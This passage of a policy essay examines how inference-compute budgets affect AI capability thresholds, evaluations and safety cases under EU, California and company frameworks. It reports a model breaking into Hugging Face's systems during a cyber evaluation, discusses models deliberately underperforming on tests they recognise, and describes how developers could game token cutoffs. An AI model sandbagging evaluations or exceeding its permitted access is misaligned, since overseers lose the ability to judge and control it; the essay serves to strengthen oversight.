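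A capability threshold with a stated budget avoids this objection. "Can write the exploit for $10,000" describes the model at a given set of prices, whether or not anyone spends the money. Safes are rated in the same way. A TL-15 rating means testers with a specified set of tools failed to break in during 15 minutes of work. The rating is a property of the safe, and it doesn't imply that the safe would withstand a longer attack.

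Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume large inference budgets. This would be possible under existing EU law, which lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but not under California's law.

Better measurement also wouldn't close a gap in the oversight of internal models. A developer can use inference compute during training, for example by having a model reason at length and then training a new model to give the same answers quickly. This compute counts towards the EU's training limit, but according to Ord the duty to accept oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing. Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose the current capabilities of their systems and their near-term plans to improve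 them.

### The case for leaving the budget open

Companies may have good reason not to put a fixed compute budget in a threshold, because a developer can game it. Suppose a rule applies only if a model succeeds within 50 million tokens, and a developer finds that its model needs 60 million. The developer could release the model with light safeguards, and anyone willing to use 20% more tokens would get the dangerous result. A developer could even avoid the rule by testing the model with a scaffold that wastes tokens.

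This problem comes from relying on one published cutoff, and evaluators can reduce it by testing at several budgets or letting an outside tester choose the largest. Leaving the budget unstated makes gaming easier in another way, because a developer could pick a small budget after seeing early results without anyone outside the company knowing.

A better argument is that safety margins can make up for the error, but this works only if the margin is larger than the error. Google DeepMind applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, so a test that somewhat underestimates the model may not cause harm. In AISI's hypothetical example, a developer with a 20% threshold might set its alarm at 10% to be safe. The model would score 5% on the test with 2 million tokens, so the alarm wouldn't go off, even though it would score 30% with the larger budget.

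AISI's measurements suggest that real gaps can be this large. On its cyber tasks, raising the token cap lengthened time horizons by about as much as a year of progress under the smaller cap. A margin meant to give six months' warning would be too small to cover that gap, so the warning would come too late. On HealthBench, by contrast, a larger budget made almost no difference, and a small margin would have been enough. Developers can rely on a margin only after measuring how much the budget affects the ability in question. They also need to repeat the measurement for new models, because the gap on cyber tasks has been growing.

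The third argument is that thresholds exist to guide judgement and don't need the precision of a legal speed limit. OpenAI's handling of Astra gives this view some support. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, although monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. It confirmed the classification on September 1, after more tests. Waiting for the model to pass an exact test at an exact budget would have delayed these precautions.

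But Astra was fairly easy to judge because the early results were alarming. Expert judgement is harder when the results look reassuring. Earlier in the summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The published explanation doesn't blame a small token budget for the mistake, but it does show that experts can underestimate dangerous capabilities, which is the same error that a small budget causes.

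Outsiders can correct such judgements only if they can see the basis for them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, generally welcomes the April 2026 update but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Publishing the budget with each result would partly address that criticism while still letting the company use its judgement.

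The arguments for leaving the budget open are therefore stronger for the threshold than for the test results. A threshold can reasonably refer to "hardened systems" in general, because the company can't foresee every change in attackers, prices and models. But when the company announces that a particular model is below the threshold, it has already run tests with particular limits. It can state those limits with little effort and without committing itself to anything about the next model.

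### When safety rests on what a model can't do

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. The evidence for this argument is limited by the budget of the tests behind it. If the model failed to break into a network with 50 million tokens, the test supports only the claim that it can't break in with that many tokens in that scaffold. To conclude that users can't break in, the developer also has to show that no relevant user will use more tokens, or that more tokens wouldn't help. A plateau in the capability curve is some evidence that more tokens wouldn't help, and forecasts from smaller budgets are weaker evidence.

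The number of runs also limits what an evaluator can conclude. If a model fails all 60 of its runs at a task, its true chance of success per run could still be almost 5%, because a model with that chance would fail 60 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below half, the evaluator would need to see about 430 failures and no successes. At $10 a run, this would cost about $4,300 per task, which is affordable for a few important tasks but expensive for a whole benchmark. The cost also rises with the budget per run.

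These calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limitations of its alignment tests. If a model deliberately did worse on a test it recognised, a larger token budget might not raise its score, and the flat curve would look like a limit on its ability.

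OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an ideal, because AI models are harder to reason about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. Where a safety case depends on a model's inability to do something, the developer could list the largest budget tested, the number of runs, the scaffold, the date and the changes that would require new tests. The developer would then need to review the argument when it launched a product like Deep Think, even if the model had passed every earlier test.
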